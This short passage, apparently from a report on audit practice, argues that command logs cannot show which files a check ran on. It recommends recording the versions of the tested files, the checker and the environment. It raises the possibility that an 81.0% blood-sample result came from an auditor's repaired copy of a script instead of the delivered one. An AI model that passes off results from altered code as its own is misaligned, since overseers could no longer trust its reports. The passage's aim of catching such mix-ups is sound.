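A command log shows that a command ran, but not whether it ran on the right files. When a lookup error gave Dong's auditor the wrong programs, a log of commands alone would have looked normal. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the exact versions of the tested files, the checking program and the environment. In the blood-sample audit, these version records would show whether the 81.0% came from the delivered script or the auditor's repaired copy.
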